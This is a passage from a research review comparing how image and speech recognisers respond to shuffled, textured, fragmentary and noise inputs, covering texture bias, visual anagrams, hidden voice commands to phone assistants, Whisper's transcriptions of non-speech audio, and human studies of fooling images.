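Brendel and Bethge first scrambled photographs into textures. Their method records which features of a trained network tend to be active together, but not where, and then builds a new image with the same statistics. A texturised image of a dog has plenty of fur and perhaps several eyes, but these parts don't form a dog. VGG-16 was 90.1% accurate on the original images and still 79.4% accurate on the texturised ones.

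The paper says that people find the texturised images much harder to recognise, but it gives no measurements for people. The test also favours VGG-16, because the texturising method preserves the internal statistics of VGG-type networks. The method does not work for the deeper ResNet and DenseNet designs.

A second test applies to any network. In BagNet, masking two distant patches together lowers a class's logit by exactly the sum of the drops from masking each one alone. In the bicycle example, if a masked patch counts as zero, masking a wheel lowers the logit by 2, masking the frame lowers it by 1, and masking both lowers it by 3. A network whose logit depended on whether the wheels were attached to the frame would not generally follow this rule. Brendel and Bethge masked about a quarter of each image, in separate squares, and compared the combined effect with the sum of the individual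 effects. VGG-16 nearly followed the rule for parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks deviated from it more, so they made more use of combinations of distant parts.

*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that when researchers shuffled the patches of an image, transformers kept more of their accuracy than convolutional networks did, although even a transformer's early layers can relate distant patches. A transformer has no built-in record of where a patch came from, so its designers add a position code to each one. In these tests, the codes apparently had only a limited effect on the label.

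In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) altered photographs in three ways. They shuffled the patches, rotated each patch separately, or covered the middle of the picture with patches from its edges. The transformers were still far more accurate than the 0.1% expected from guessing. In some examples, including a magpie and a keeshond (a breed of dog), the network kept the original label with high confidence, although Qin and colleagues consider the altered image unrecognisable.

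They then trained a transformer only on shuffled photographs and tested it on intact ones. It reached 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, about 5 percentage points below the same design with ordinary training. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other artistic versions of the same classes, the gap was 17 points. The content of separate patches is therefore enough to classify most ImageNet photographs, as it was for BagNet, but it is much less reliable when the style of the picture changes.

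### Texture against shape

Shuffling leaves both the local texture and many small pieces of outline in the image. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) separates texture from shape using style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another. One of the resulting images has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence, followed by "indri" (a lemur) at 26.4% and "black swan" at 9.6%. It gave the same top label, with 81.4% confidence, to a close-up of elephant skin that showed no elephant outline.

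In this test, people chose the shape about 95% of the time, whereas standard networks such as ResNet-50 chose the texture on 70% to 80% of trials, according to Doshi and colleagues. Geirhos and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with the pictures redrawn in other styles. Texture was then a poor guide to the class, and the network learned to rely on shape.

The result became the standard evidence that networks recognise textures and people recognise shapes. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to it:

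- The "texture" often included colour and bits of outline from the second object, so a network that chose it wasn't necessarily responding to texture alone.
- The texture filled the background as well as the object, which gave it a much larger share of the image than the shape had.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each class, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

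The second objection matters most for a network that adds up local evidence, because every patch of elephant skin in the background adds to the total for "elephant". Doshi and colleagues tested this objection by removing the texture from the background and leaving it on the object. The measured preference for shape rose substantially across 86 networks. The rise was about as large as the one from training on redrawn images, but it required no change to the networks.

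So the conflict test measures a preference that depends partly on how much of each cue the image contains. Most people would label the elephant-skinned cat differently from the network, but a network that labels it "elephant" might still recognise a cat's shape when the image contains no elephant skin.

### People recognise jumbled photographs too

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They took 800 photographs in 16 everyday categories, cut each into a 3-by-3 or 6-by-6 grid, and shuffled the squares. In other versions they smoothed away the texture or removed the colour. Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of the 16 categories or "not clear". The researchers counted a network as correct only if it gave the right category more than 50% confidence.

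A standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its original accuracy on the 3-by-3 shuffles and 80% when the texture was smoothed away, so it did not depend heavily on the overall arrangement or on texture. On the 6-by-6 shuffles it kept 28%, while people kept 76%. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern procedure kept 62%, and ConvNeXtV2, a later convolutional design, kept 65%.

In this test, people recognised the jumbled objects and the older network did not. People assigned most of the shuffled photographs to the right class even though they could answer "not clear", so most were not fooling inputs. This casts doubt on assumptions that shuffled photographs are unrecognisable, although the number of pieces makes a great difference. Choosing among 16 categories is also easier than naming an object unaided, and most of the photographs probably showed their objects clearly, since another ResNet-50 had classified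 them with very high confidence.

The standard ResNet-50's steep fall on small pieces may be due to the shuffling breaking the parts themselves. That explanation is simpler than supposing the network is more sensitive to arrangement than people are. BagNet adds up 33-pixel patches and ignores their arrangement by design, yet fine shuffling would destroy nearly all of them. The 6-by-6 grid cuts a 224-pixel image into squares about 37 pixels wide, and a patch fits inside such a square in only five positions across and five down. Over the whole image, only about 2% of the possible patches would escape being cut, compared with about 43% for the 3-by-3 grid. Burgert and colleagues interpret their result in much the same way, as reliance on *local shape*, meaning the shape of parts. ResNet-50's 83% on the larger pieces suggests that it relied on the parts but mostly not on their arrangement.

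The contrast with Baker and Elder's results probably comes from the kind of picture used. A piece of a shuffled photograph may still contain an eye, a paw or striped fur, any of which can identify the animal, whereas a piece of a silhouette contains only a stretch of outline. When the halves of a silhouette no longer fit together, people have little else to identify the animal by. The Frankenstein silhouettes are therefore better candidates for fooling inputs than most shuffled photographs.

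Even where people hesitate, the original label can be a reasonable answer. A classifier with 1,000 classes has no class for "bear in pieces", and "bear" is closer than any other label. The confidence could still be wrong. Burgert and colleagues recorded which category people chose, but a person who picks "bear" for a jumble of fur and claws may be far less certain than one looking at an intact bear.

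### Sixteen pieces that make two animals

Shuffling an image is a limited test of whether a network uses arrangement, because a network that keeps the same label may be ignoring the arrangement or may be recognising the object from its parts, as people do. Doshi and colleagues avoided this ambiguity with *visual anagrams*, pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

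The researchers made the pairs with a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. At every step, the model made one prediction for the pieces in the first order and another for the pieces in the second. The researchers put the second prediction back into the first order and added the two together, so the picture gradually came to make sense in both orders.

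The 72 pairs showed nine kinds of animal. A network had to name both animals in a pair correctly, which guessing would achieve about once in 81 attempts. A network that responded only to which pieces were present would give both images the same label and fail every time. The table shows some of the results from the 86 networks.

| Network | Trained on | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 77.8% |
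| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | images with class labels | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | images with class labels | 16.7% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | images with class labels | 5.5% |

The best networks came close to the score of the people Doshi and colleagues tested. In principle, a network might have identified the animals from small details where two pieces meet. BagNet could have used such details but scored low, so they evidently gave it little help.

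The first and third networks are vision transformers of the same size, with almost the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs (75.0% and 76.4%), but one got 56 of the 72 pairs right and the other got 17. Neither a transformer design nor high accuracy on photographs therefore guarantees that a network uses arrangement. The difference comes from something in the training, but the two networks learned from different images and different kinds of label, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

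Several methods that raise a network's preference for shape in the conflict test, including training on redrawn images and adversarial training, did little or nothing to improve performance on the anagrams. Doshi and colleagues argue that a network can score higher in the conflict test by responding less to texture, without getting any better at recognising whole shapes.

To find the mechanism, they restricted one layer of DINOv2 at a time so that each patch could draw information only from patches one or two steps away. The anagram score fell sharply when they did this to the middle layers, but hardly changed when they blocked only the nearby patches instead. The ViT-B/16 with the low score depended less on distant patches.

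In ResNet-50, the internal features of a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces were more similar than those of two wolves made from different pieces, right up to the last layer. The same was true in the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a network trained with captions, but in its later layers the two wolves were more similar.

Given these findings, the claim that deep networks do not use the arrangement of parts is too broad. It seems about right for many networks trained only on ImageNet labels, but wrong for some trained in other ways. Doshi, Fel and colleagues continued the work in *When Models See Wholes* (2026), a conference presentation on how such networks come to process whole shapes.

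However, a high anagram score does not show how a network would treat a Frankenstein bear. Every anagram shows a recognisable animal, and the scoring limited each network's choice to the nine animals. A network could use the arrangement of parts to tell a wolf from an elephant and still give a confident label to an arrangement that forms neither.

### How little of a picture is enough

Networks can also give confident labels when most of the object is missing. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the smallest set of pixels in a photograph that would keep a network confident in its original label. They use *overinterpretation* to mean that a network finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that mean nothing to people.

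For the small CIFAR-10 photographs, Carter and colleagues masked each pixel in turn, replacing it with the average value over all images, and measured how much confidence fell. They permanently masked the pixel whose masking lowered confidence least, then repeated the process on the rest. The last pixels left are the ones the label depends on most, and they kept just enough of these to hold confidence above a chosen threshold. Masking all 1,024 pixels of an image this way takes more than 500,000 tests. For the larger ImageNet photographs, they used the slope of the confidence to rank all the pixels at once and removed them in batches.

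On average, classifiers needed less than 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, or about 50 pixels scattered over an otherwise blank square, to reach 99% confidence. Carter and colleagues then kept exactly 5% of every test image and compared accuracy on these fragments with accuracy on the full images.

| | Full image | Selected 5% | Random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
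| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |
| People | about 94% | 19.2% | not tested |

The networks were slightly more confident about the selected fragments than about the full photographs. Four people who tried to classify fragments of 100 images were right 19% of the time. That is better than the 10% expected from guessing, perhaps because a patch of blue suggests a plane, a ship or a bird. Their accuracy rose as the researchers restored more of the image. Four people is a small group, but the networks scored more than 92%, a gap too large for the group's size to matter much. Most of these fragments meet the definition used for fooling inputs, and every visible pixel comes unaltered from a real photograph of the class.

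There is good reason to doubt that these fragments are evidence about photographs, though. The 50 or so pixels are genuine, but a search chose them, and there are more than 10 to the power 80 ways to choose 50 pixels from 1,024. With that many options, the search could build a pattern that suits one network's peculiarities, much as Kumano and colleagues did with five coloured pixels on a black background. The networks did no better than chance on random fragments, which supports this view.

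A test on other networks also suggests that the fragments did not contain what networks in general use to recognise a horse. One ResNet18 correctly labelled 94.8% of the fragments that the researchers had selected with it. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, correctly labelled 25.8% of them, and VGG16 correctly labelled 27.5%.

Carter and colleagues argue that the fragments nevertheless contain real regularities of the dataset. They trained new networks only on selected fragments, and these networks reached 92% to 95% accuracy on selected fragments of new images. Networks trained and tested on random fragments reached only 50% to 54%. But the first network's label determined which pixels were kept in each image, including the test images, so the choice of pixels could itself carry information about that label. A new network could learn to use this information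 even if the pixels' colours revealed little about the object. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, a network trained on whole photographs gives near-certain labels to fragments that people cannot identify.

The ImageNet fragments are easier to interpret. Inception v3, a convolutional network, needed on average 9.14% of an image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. These pixels were often near the image borders and away from the object. For a pizza they followed the edge of the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky.

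Bamboo is reasonable evidence for a panda, and training rewards the correct label whatever part of the picture produced it. A person who saw only bamboo might also guess "panda" if they had to, but they would hardly be 90% sure.

Further results suggest that reliance on small fragments is also linked to errors on ordinary images. When a CIFAR-10 network misclassified a photograph, fewer pixels on average were enough to produce the wrong label than were enough for a correct one, although the network was less confident. Combining several networks increased both accuracy and the number of pixels needed. An adversarially trained network still gave confident labels to tiny fragments.

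This doesn't mean that networks need less of an object than people do. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested people and a large set of models on objects whose outlines had been broken into pieces. With only 35% of the pieces left, people still identified half of the objects, while most models were barely above chance, even after the researchers adapted the models' final stage to the task. People can join short line segments that point along the same curve, and most of the models apparently could not. Carter and colleagues chose pixels by their effect on a network's confidence, so the pixels didn't have to follow an outline that a person could complete.

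The largest models again differed from the rest. Models trained on more data did better, and they gained more when the pieces were line segments, which showed the outline's direction, than when they were dots. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images and text, performed almost exactly as people did.

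## Do speech and sound recognisers accept noise as words or music?

Unlike image classifiers, which usually receive every pixel value, speech recognisers have traditionally discarded most of a recording before any trained model processes it. Sounds that people hear as quite different can therefore become nearly identical to the model. In 2015 and 2016, researchers used this to make phones carry out commands played as noises that most listeners could not understand. Newer recognisers, which write a transcript piece by piece, also transcribe noise as words when nobody is trying to fool them, as when one transcribed the sound of a jackhammer as "thank you".

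### What the features leave out

*Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes the stages of a typical speech recogniser of that time. The recogniser first removes frequencies that matter little for speech and passages that are too quiet. Noise gets through if it is loud enough and in the range of the human voice. The recogniser then cuts the recording into short frames and reduces each frame to a few numbers called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. A trained model matches these numbers to phonemes, the units of sound that distinguish one word from another. The last stage uses grammar and context to choose between possible transcripts.

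Calculating the MFCCs of a frame takes four steps:

1. Measure the power of the sound at each frequency. This discards the phase, meaning the point each wave has reached in its cycle.
2. Add up the powers of neighbouring frequencies in bands. If a band covers two frequencies, powers of 9 and 1 give the same total as powers of 5 and 5.
3. Take the logarithm of each band's total.
4. Describe how these logarithms rise and fall from band to band, usually keeping only the broad outline.

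*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) reports that CMU Sphinx, an open-source speech recogniser, turns each frame of 410 pressure readings into 13 numbers (MFCCs) and starts a new frame every 160 readings. At 16,000 readings a second, each second of sound becomes 100 frames, or 1,300 numbers. Doubling the height of every wave multiplies the power in each frequency band by four, which adds the same amount to every logarithm. Sphinx removes such differences in overall loudness by subtracting a running average from each coefficient. It also calculates how the 13 numbers change over time, but these extra values are derived from the same MFCCs, so they don't restore any of the lost information.

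A second of sound is thus a list of 16,000 numbers, and its features put only 1,300 conditions on them. A huge range of waveforms must share the features of any spoken word, and a recogniser that works from the features alone has to give them all the same transcript. This is a form of excessive invariance that the designers built in before any training. (Model metamers, which match a sound's activations inside a trained network, apply the same idea to later stages.)

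The loss would be harmless if people could not hear the differences either. The designers of MFCCs modelled them on human hearing, and the bands, for example, reflect the ear's difficulty in separating nearby frequencies. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether people hear what the features leave out.

### Commands that phones understood and listeners did not

*Cocaine Noodles* is named after a phrase that Google Now, a voice assistant on Android phones, often mistook for its wake-up phrase, "OK Google". Vaidya and colleagues wanted sounds that were much harder for people to recognise as speech, so they made obscured versions of five commands, such as opening a website or sending a text message. They played these from speakers about 30 cm from a Samsung phone in a fairly quiet room, and every command they had selected worked.

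They then paid people online to write down what they heard. More than 95% transcribed the clear "OK Google" perfectly. For the obscured version, the median transcript had as many phoneme errors as the phrase has phonemes. The researchers had picked the commands partly for being hard to understand, so this isn't a general success rate. Listeners also guessed "facebook.com" more often than "xkcd.com", a less popular site, so they were probably using what they knew to fill in what they couldn't hear.

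Carlini and colleagues tested obscured commands in harder conditions. They played the commands through loudspeakers about three metres from an iPhone 6 and a Samsung Galaxy S4, both running Google's recogniser, while recordings of places such as a casino and a shopping mall played in the background. Online listeners again transcribed the commands, and four of the researchers judged whether each transcript had the right meaning, without knowing which version the listener had heard.

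| Command | Phones, clear | Phones, obscured | Listeners, clear | Listeners, obscured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OK Google | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| Turn on airplane mode | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| Call 911 | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |
| All three | 85% | 60% | 81% | 41% |

Listeners understood the obscured "Call 911" far more often than the phones did, so it was not a fooling input. The researchers had believed it was unintelligible, which shows how unreliable such judgements can be when the judge already knows what the command says. Excluding that command, the phones accepted 70% of the obscured commands and listeners understood 24%.

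A second experiment, on the speech recogniser Sphinx, found a much wider gap between machine and human recognition. The researchers knew Sphinx's internal workings in full. They played one obscured command 100 times from half a metre away in a quiet room, and Sphinx recognised it 82 times. Only one of 377 listener transcripts of such commands had the right meaning, compared with 74% of transcripts of ordinary speech.

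Asking for a transcript implies that there is something to transcribe, so Carlini and colleagues also placed an obscured phrase between two ordinary spoken ones and let listeners decide what to transcribe. Only 24% tried to transcribe the obscured phrase. Most apparently did not take it for speech, which is close to putting it in Tramèr's garbage class.

The version of Sphinx tested used statistical models of phonemes, not a neural network, so this weakness is not limited to neural networks. The results cover only a handful of English phrases on systems that are now a decade old. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) noted that such attacks often depended on close knowledge of one model and on particular microphones and speakers, and their own study aimed to remove both restrictions.

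### Music, and sounds that are not there

A music-genre recogniser usually chooses from a fixed list, such as blues, jazz and metal, so it assigns a genre even to traffic noise unless it can reject inputs. High accuracy on real music doesn't show that it identifies genres by musical properties. In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) looked for the causes of such systems' behaviour. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended movements.

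Sturm argued in the title of an earlier paper that classification accuracy is not enough. Sturm's tests for a "horse" resemble the ones that exposed Hans. The tester changes something about a recording that should not affect its genre, and if the label changes, the system was relying on that property.

Such a test shows that a system reacts to something people would ignore, which is the fault that adversarial examples exploit. It gives only indirect evidence about false acceptance because it starts from real music. A system that recognises a genre by some quirk of the recordings might give the same label to any noise with that quirk, but the test doesn't measure how often this happens.

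Audio-language models take a recording and a written question, so they are not limited to a list of genres. In *HalluAudio*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten of these models whether a clip belonged to a named genre, and the models were right between 46% and 80% of the time. Two scored exactly 50%, which is consistent with giving the same answer to every question.

Zhao and colleagues also asked models whether a recording contained a sound chosen at random from a list of labels. Kimi-Audio was right on only 6.4% of these questions, although it scored 93.6% on a more ordinary set of questions about which sounds were present. Qwen2-Audio scored 11.4% and 97.6%. A model that answered "yes" to almost everything would get roughly these scores, and the researchers found that both models answered "yes" too often, even though "no" was an available answer. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 98.2% and 88.0%,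 so not all such models have this problem.

### Transcripts of silence

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Its encoder turns sound into internal features, and its decoder turns those features into text. A recording without speech should produce an empty transcript, so any words in the transcript are invented, which is usually called hallucination.

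In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) ran the speech recogniser Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips of noise, silence and everyday sounds, after removing every clip whose tags suggested speech, singing or music. Whisper produced words for 40.3% of the clips.

In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) found higher rates for the same version: 61.9% for the faint background noise of quiet rooms, 97.0% for music and 89.9% for other sounds. The 61.9% figure comes from only 42 clips, and some of the music may include singing. If a lone full stop counts as output, all three rates rise to 100%.

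Studies disagree partly because they differ in what they count. Whisper's decoder also estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech, and the surrounding program can use this estimate to discard text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) discarded the text whenever that probability was above 60%, and Whisper large-v3 still produced a transcript for 76% of the recordings in UrbanSound8K, a collection of city sounds. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) discarded text only if the decoder's confidence in it was also low, and reported a rate of 96% for the same collection.

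The kind of sound makes a fairly small difference to how often Whisper writes words. Barański and colleagues found rates from 31% for background and environmental sounds to 49% for sounds with no clear source. Length matters more. When they cut or extended 200 recordings to set lengths, Whisper wrote words for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second versions. The same recording often produced different words at different lengths.

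The hallucinated text is repetitive. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up about 35% of all the hallucinations, and the ten most common outputs made up more than half. Sometimes the text is related to the sound. Animal noises often produced words such as "woof", and Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala give an example in which a barking dog became "dog, dog, dog, dog", which reasonably describes the recording although nobody said those words.

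Gaps in real speech can have the same effect. Barański and colleagues took 80 spoken clips that Whisper transcribed correctly and added other sounds before or after the speech. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of the transcripts when the added sound lasted one second and in 44.5% when it lasted thirty seconds. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study in which Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper on recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that can cause long pauses. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of those inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses.

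The problem rarely shows up in ordinary speech datasets. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips where Whisper either repeated itself at length or wrote words although a separate speech detector found no voice. Such clips made up 54.7% of the sample from AudioSet, which is uncut YouTube sound, but only 0.41% of the sample from GigaSpeech, which contains podcasts and YouTube recordings trimmed to the speech. A recogniser with this fault can therefore still do very well on a standard test that contains almost no recordings whose correct transcript is empty.

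Less is known about how often newer audio-language models invent speech. Zhao and colleagues played noise to eleven of them and asked what the speaker was saying. Ten answered correctly at most 8.4% of the time, while Llama-Omni2 did so 99.9% of the time. However, a wrong answer may not be an invented sentence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, refused to answer many questions elsewhere in the benchmark.

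### Filling a gap with likely text

A genre classifier labels static because its list has no "none of these" option. That explanation doesn't apply to Whisper, which can end the transcript before writing a word and also estimates the probability that the audio contains no speech.

The difference lies in how it produces text. The decoder picks each piece of text according to its probability given the sound and the text so far:

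P(next piece | sound, text so far).

Clear speech in the audio largely determines which words the decoder chooses. Zolkepli argues that without clear speech, the decoder relies on learned patterns of which text is likely, and continues fluently because its training rewarded fluent text.

This also makes Whisper's confidence misleading. Unlike a genre classifier's confidence, which compares one label with the others on its list, Whisper's also reflects how well the words fit together. Suppose the decoder gives "thanks" a probability of 30%, then "for" 90% and "watching" 95%. The first word is little more than a guess, but the other two are predictable from the words before them, whatever the recording contains. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities average −0.45. By default, Whisper's filter flags a transcript as doubtful only if this average is below −1, so the phrase passes.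 Aparin and colleagues report that hallucinated text often has high average confidence, and that the no-speech probability for the same clips is often unexpectedly low.

Aparin and colleagues also suggest that Whisper's training data may have paired silence, noise or music with unrelated text. If many videos end with music and a subtitle credit, training teaches the model to write the credit when it receives the music. The two explanations can both be true, but this one would explain the choice of phrases better than a general knowledge of English does, because "subtitles by the amara org community" is not a common sentence.

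The sound still has some influence on whether Whisper produces text. Aparin and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's activations to predict which non-speech clips would produce text. Given one clip that produced text and one that didn't, the classifier could tell which was which about 77% of the time, so the fault is not confined to the decoder.

### Remedies from 2025 and 2026

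The simplest remedy is to remove the non-speech parts of a recording before Whisper receives it. Barański and colleagues tried this on speech with other sounds added before or after it. Whisper alone had a word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken) of 104.8%, because it added so many words. Using a speech detector called SileroVAD reduced this to 8.0%, and the share of transcripts with detected hallucinations from 21.3% to 0.2%.

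They also tried deleting repetitions and phrases on a list of known hallucinations. This brought detected hallucinations to zero, but only because their measure counted exactly those repetitions and phrases. The word error rate was 17.1%, so the method helped less than the speech detector. Using both brought the word error rate to 6.5%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built their own phrase list, and it reduced the rate on city sounds only from 76.1% to 75.4%. A list misses new phrases, and it can't safely include "thank you", which people often say.

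Other methods change the model's activations while it runs. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared non-speech clips that produced text with clips that did not, and found a few directions in the decoder's activations that distinguished the two groups. They then removed the part of each activation that lay along those directions, but only when Whisper rated speech as unlikely. With this method, Whisper large-v3 had an average hallucination rate of 4.1% across three collections of sounds, but it also rejected 2.9% of the clearer speech recordings in a standard test. An ordinary speech detector seems the better choice, because it rejected no real speech and gave fewer word errors, with a hallucination rate of 5.2%.

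Aparin and colleagues altered the encoder's activations instead. Their rate fell from 86.9% to 27.3%, but the character error rate on one set of Chinese speech rose from 9% to 60%. They think the error rate rose partly because the tool they used to find the relevant features had not been trained on Chinese.

Retraining can make Whisper less likely to transcribe non-speech sounds as words. Aparin and colleagues cite Calm-Whisper, a 2025 method that retrains a few decoder components on non-speech clips paired with empty transcripts. The retrained model reportedly produced text for 15.5% of city-sound clips, with little loss of accuracy on English speech.

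Zolkepli warns that training on non-speech clips can simply make a model less likely to write anything. A Malay version of Whisper trained partly on non-speech audio wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds other than music. But when the test clips contained real speech of phrases that are often hallucinated, such as "thank you for watching", it recovered only 41% of them, compared with 70% for Whisper large-v3.

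Zolkepli therefore trained models on both non-speech sound with an empty transcript and computer-generated speech of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. Adding the spoken phrases reduced invented words in 31 of 33 otherwise identical pairs of training runs and improved recognition of the phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for one of the 42 quiet-room clips, down from 26. On real recordings without voices, gathered largely by searching for Whisper's failures, the share given words fell from 99.9% to 47.8%. Average errors across 58 languages increased.

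The improvement in recognising the phrases may partly reflect better recognition of synthetic voices, since the test phrases were computer-generated too. Adding the same amount of any other speech might have worked equally well, because leaving the phrases out raised the share of training clips with an empty transcript from 47% to 77%.

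## When people are tested, do they recognise anything in these inputs?

Whether people recognise anything depends on how researchers make the inputs and how they ask the question. Given a short list, people can often pick the label that a network gave a fooling image, but this doesn't mean they think the image shows that object. Researchers have also made noise that reproduces a network's internal activations for a real photograph. People do little better than chance at labelling this noise, even when they choose from a list.

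### Choosing a label from a list

Zhou and Firestone's *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports eight experiments. In the first, 200 people chose between two labels for each fooling image. On average, they chose the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

Colour alone could explain some of these choices. For a golden blob that the network labelled "bagel", a participant might have rejected "pinwheel" because pinwheels are rarely golden. Zhou and Firestone therefore ran the test again with the network's second choice as the alternative, so for the blob, participants chose between "bagel" and "pretzel". In another version they showed all 48 labels at once, and in a third they asked participants "What is this?" instead of asking them to guess the machine's answer. In each version, about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance.

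These percentages are the share of participants who counted as agreeing with the network. With 48 labels, someone who guesses will match the network on an average of one image out of 48. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it on two or more images as agreeing, plus half of those who matched it on exactly one. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that 45% of participants would count as agreeing by this method if they guessed without seeing the images. The real figure was about twice that, so the images clearly gave people some information about the labels. But average agreement was only 10%, or about five of the 48 images, and none of the 335 participants matched the network on 24 or more.

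Agreement varied widely between images. One image that the network labelled "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, whereas agreement on 21 of the 48 images was at or below chance. For at least three-quarters of the images, people's most common choice differed from the network's label. But Zhou and Firestone report that the network's label was among people's five most common choices for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% by chance.

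### How the list changes the score

Dujmović and colleagues think that people were making educated guesses from simple features such as colour and curvature. For example, one image contains a bright orange curve, and the network labels the image "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. A viewer might see no volcano in it but think that, say, 12 of the 48 labels, including "volcano", could go with an orange curve. That viewer would pick at random among whichever of those 12 were offered.

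Suppose the viewer must choose between "volcano" and one label drawn at random from the other 47. The drawn label is one of the 11 other plausible ones 23% of the time, and the viewer then has to guess. The other 77% of the time, "volcano" is the only plausible answer. The viewer therefore picks "volcano" about 88% of the time (77% plus half of 23%). The table gives the same viewer's scores with other lists, next to real people's average scores over sets of fooling images.

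| Labels on offer | Chance | Imaginary viewer | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label and one random label | 50% | 88% | 74% |
| Network's label and three random labels | 25% | 70% | 50% |
| Network's label and three plausible rivals | 25% | 25% | 29% |
| All 48 labels | 2% | 8% | 10% |
| All 48 labels and "none of these" | 2% | 0% | not tested |

The imaginary viewer sees the same thing in every row and never sees a volcano. The number 12 is invented, but real people's scores rise and fall depending on the list in much the same way.

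The real scores for four labels come from an experiment by Dujmović and colleagues on ten of the 48 images. For the orange curve, the plausible rivals were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network gave these almost no confidence, although they are also among its 1,000 classes. So the network could single out one class from the curve, while people could only narrow it down to a group of classes.

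This test was hard because the researchers chose rival labels that resembled the image. In a later experiment, they used 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way, and chose the rival labels using descriptions from 20 other people. Agreement with the networks fell below chance, as one would expect if some of the rival labels described the images better. With random rival labels, people still agreed with the networks well above chance. Even images that fool many networks thus contain something that people associate with the class, though not enough for them to choose its label over others that resemble the image.

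### Static, and looking like a thing

People find little to recognise in some fooling images. Zhou and Firestone showed participants eight of Nguyen and colleagues' evolved static images together with five photographs of a class, such as robins, and asked which static image matched the photographs. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that people agreed with the network 29% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance, and Zhou and Firestone found that people improved with practice. Very close inspection reveals a small "object" near the centre of many of these images.

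Dujmović and colleagues used gradient ascent to make their own static, which AlexNet or ResNet-18 labelled with more than 99% confidence. People who chose among three such images did no better than chance, either overall or on any single image. People also did no better than chance on the evolved static that a digit network had labelled 0 to 9.

Fooling images of the same class can also differ greatly in how much they resemble it. The researchers asked 100 people which of five "penguin" images looked most and least like a penguin, and did the same for nine other classes. New participants then chose the network's label well above chance for the most typical images and below chance for the least typical. The network was equally confident about both sets, so its confidence did not predict how closely an image would resemble its class to people.

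Zhou and Firestone concede that their participants probably didn't recognise most of the images, in the sense of quickly and spontaneously matching them to a known object. They point out that a cloud can look like a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. People can make this distinction, but the participants, like a classifier, had to pick a label.

The two groups therefore disagree more about what the data imply than about the data themselves. Zhou and Firestone show that the network's label is often not arbitrary, while Dujmović and colleagues show that people would seldom settle on it. Most of these images still count as fooling inputs, because people would probably reject every label if allowed to. Neither group gave people that option, though Borji's pilot with five people did.

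### Speech that nobody could write down

With sounds too, the results depend on how people are asked. When Carlini and colleagues asked people to transcribe commands obscured for the speech recogniser Sphinx, only one of 377 transcripts had the right meaning. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, argue that transcription is too hard a test, because people may take in part of a message but be unable to write it down. They used Carlini's method to obscure familiar phrases such as "laughter is the best medicine", and recruited 100 listeners for each of five experiments. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

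| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Tell an obscured phrase from the same clip played backwards | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single clip contains speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a phrase | 67.6% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

Seeing the possible answers might have helped people hear the words, so Lepori and Firestone repeated the missing-word task and showed the options only after the clip ended. On trials where listeners played the clip just once, they were still right 69.8% of the time.

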